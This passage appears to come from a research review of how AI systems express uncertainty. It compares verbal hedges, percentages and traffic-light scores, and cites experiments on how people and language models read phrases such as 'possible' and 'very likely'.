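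The improvement instead appears across all the answers this group saw. Even when wrong answers carried no hedge, the group accepted only 56.4% of them, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Occasional hedges may have reminded people that the system could be wrong, so they checked every answer more carefully. Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify, which appeared under every answer, may have worked in a similar way. The first-person group, which had 92 people, may also have included more careful participants by chance.

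Hedges prompted some checking of individual answers. People in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. If the hedges had followed the model's hidden confidence, like the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis, people could have focused their checking on answers more likely to be wrong.

People also interpret hedges differently. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten thought the question was inherently difficult, and five thought the hedge was meant to get them to check the answer. A few suspected it was meant to make the system seem human or to avoid liability. Someone who dismisses a hedge as a legal precaution may have little reason to check the answer.

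This result is hard to compare with that of Villavicencio and colleagues' similar medical experiment, where an informative percentage brought no detectable benefit. Kim and colleagues tested hedges rather than a percentage, and the two studies used different AI answers and participants. Even without a score, Villavicencio and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers (47%, compared with 67% in Kim and colleagues' study), so there were fewer errors for a warning to prevent. The hedges also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, whereas a percentage leaves it in place.

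### Translating numbers into words

A fair comparison of words and numbers would show two groups the same answers with the same underlying confidence and change only the format. Kim and colleagues' experiment had no numeric group. Warren and colleagues came closer by pairing the same answers with 85% or "high confidence" and with 30% or "low confidence". But if readers take "high confidence" to mean 95%, the label expresses more confidence than the 85% it was matched with.

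In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave numbers for 14 uncertainty phrases in statements whose truth they couldn't check. Stronger phrases received higher numbers on average, but people can disagree widely about what a phrase means. The human average for "possible" is about 37%, yet *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes earlier research in which people split between values near zero and values near 50%. A designer who replaced 37% with "possible" would therefore mislead many readers.

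Language models seem to convert these phrases into numbers much as people do. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models do this for 11 phrases and compared the results with averages from older studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51%. A reader may therefore take a model's "possible" or "unlikely" to mean a lower chance than the model would give it.

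Petridis and colleagues also tested what happens when a model converts a number into a word and then, in a separate request, converts the word back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 26.8 points for the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Answering 50 every time would have produced a slightly smaller average error than GPT-5.4 nano did. A product that uses a small model to turn scores into words could lose most of the information before anyone reads it.

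#### What "very likely" says about correctness

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about models and people. They estimate from earlier studies that people take "very likely" to mean 85.3%, and they put the value for GPT-4o at only 35.5%.

Petridis and colleagues asked models what phrases of uncertainty mean, while Duan and colleagues looked at how the phrases relate to correct answers. Duan's team prompted GPT-4o to use these phrases while answering questions, including a set of science questions called SciQ, and graded the answers. They then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. The two measures can differ because a model could define "very likely" as 85% and still write it beside answers that are usually wrong.

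The figure of 35.5% comes from a method that averaged the values of phrases when an answer contained several, and encouraged similarly worded phrases to have similar values. It is therefore not a direct count of how often "very likely" answers were right. Some results look unreliable. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly the same value, while "likely" has a value of zero. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that rare phrases are a problem for the method. The study gives good reason to check how a model uses such phrases, but 35.5% is too uncertain to use as the numeric equivalent of "very likely".

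With a percentage, readers don't have to guess which number a word such as "likely" stands for. The percentage can still be wrong, because a model can write "85%" beside answers that are right much less often.

### Decimals and traffic lights

Only one of the comparisons between formats here gave both groups the same underlying scores. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) asked 104 people to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, participants chose one of eight prepared replies, which a simulated AI had ranked. One group saw each reply's score as a decimal, such as 0.57, and the other saw a green, yellow or red traffic light.

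The AI ranked the right reply first for eight of the ten emails and second for the other two. These two errors produced opposite results:

| Score of the wrong reply, ranked first | Score of the right reply, ranked second | Correct choices with decimals | Correct choices with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (yellow) | 0.24 (red) | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 (yellow) | 0.43 (yellow) | 66% | 88% |

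Both differences were significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.007). Markus and colleagues suggest that in the first case, the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply. In the second case, both replies had the same colour, so people had to decide for themselves, while those who saw decimals could follow the higher number.

Both groups' displays used the same scores, but the traffic lights showed less information than the numbers. They sorted the scores into three categories, which hid the difference between 0.57 and 0.43. This helped here because the wrong reply had the higher score. If the AI had ranked the two replies correctly, hiding the difference could have made people less accurate. A finer colour scale would preserve more of the information and allow a better comparison of colours with numbers.

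The difficulty of the emails may also explain part of the pattern. People who saw decimals did better on one email where the AI was right (96% versus 80%), and the researchers could not explain why. Over all ten emails, people chose correctly 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with traffic lights, and they rated the two versions as similarly demanding. Everyone saw the emails in the same order. No group saw the AI's ranking without scores, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than showing no scores.
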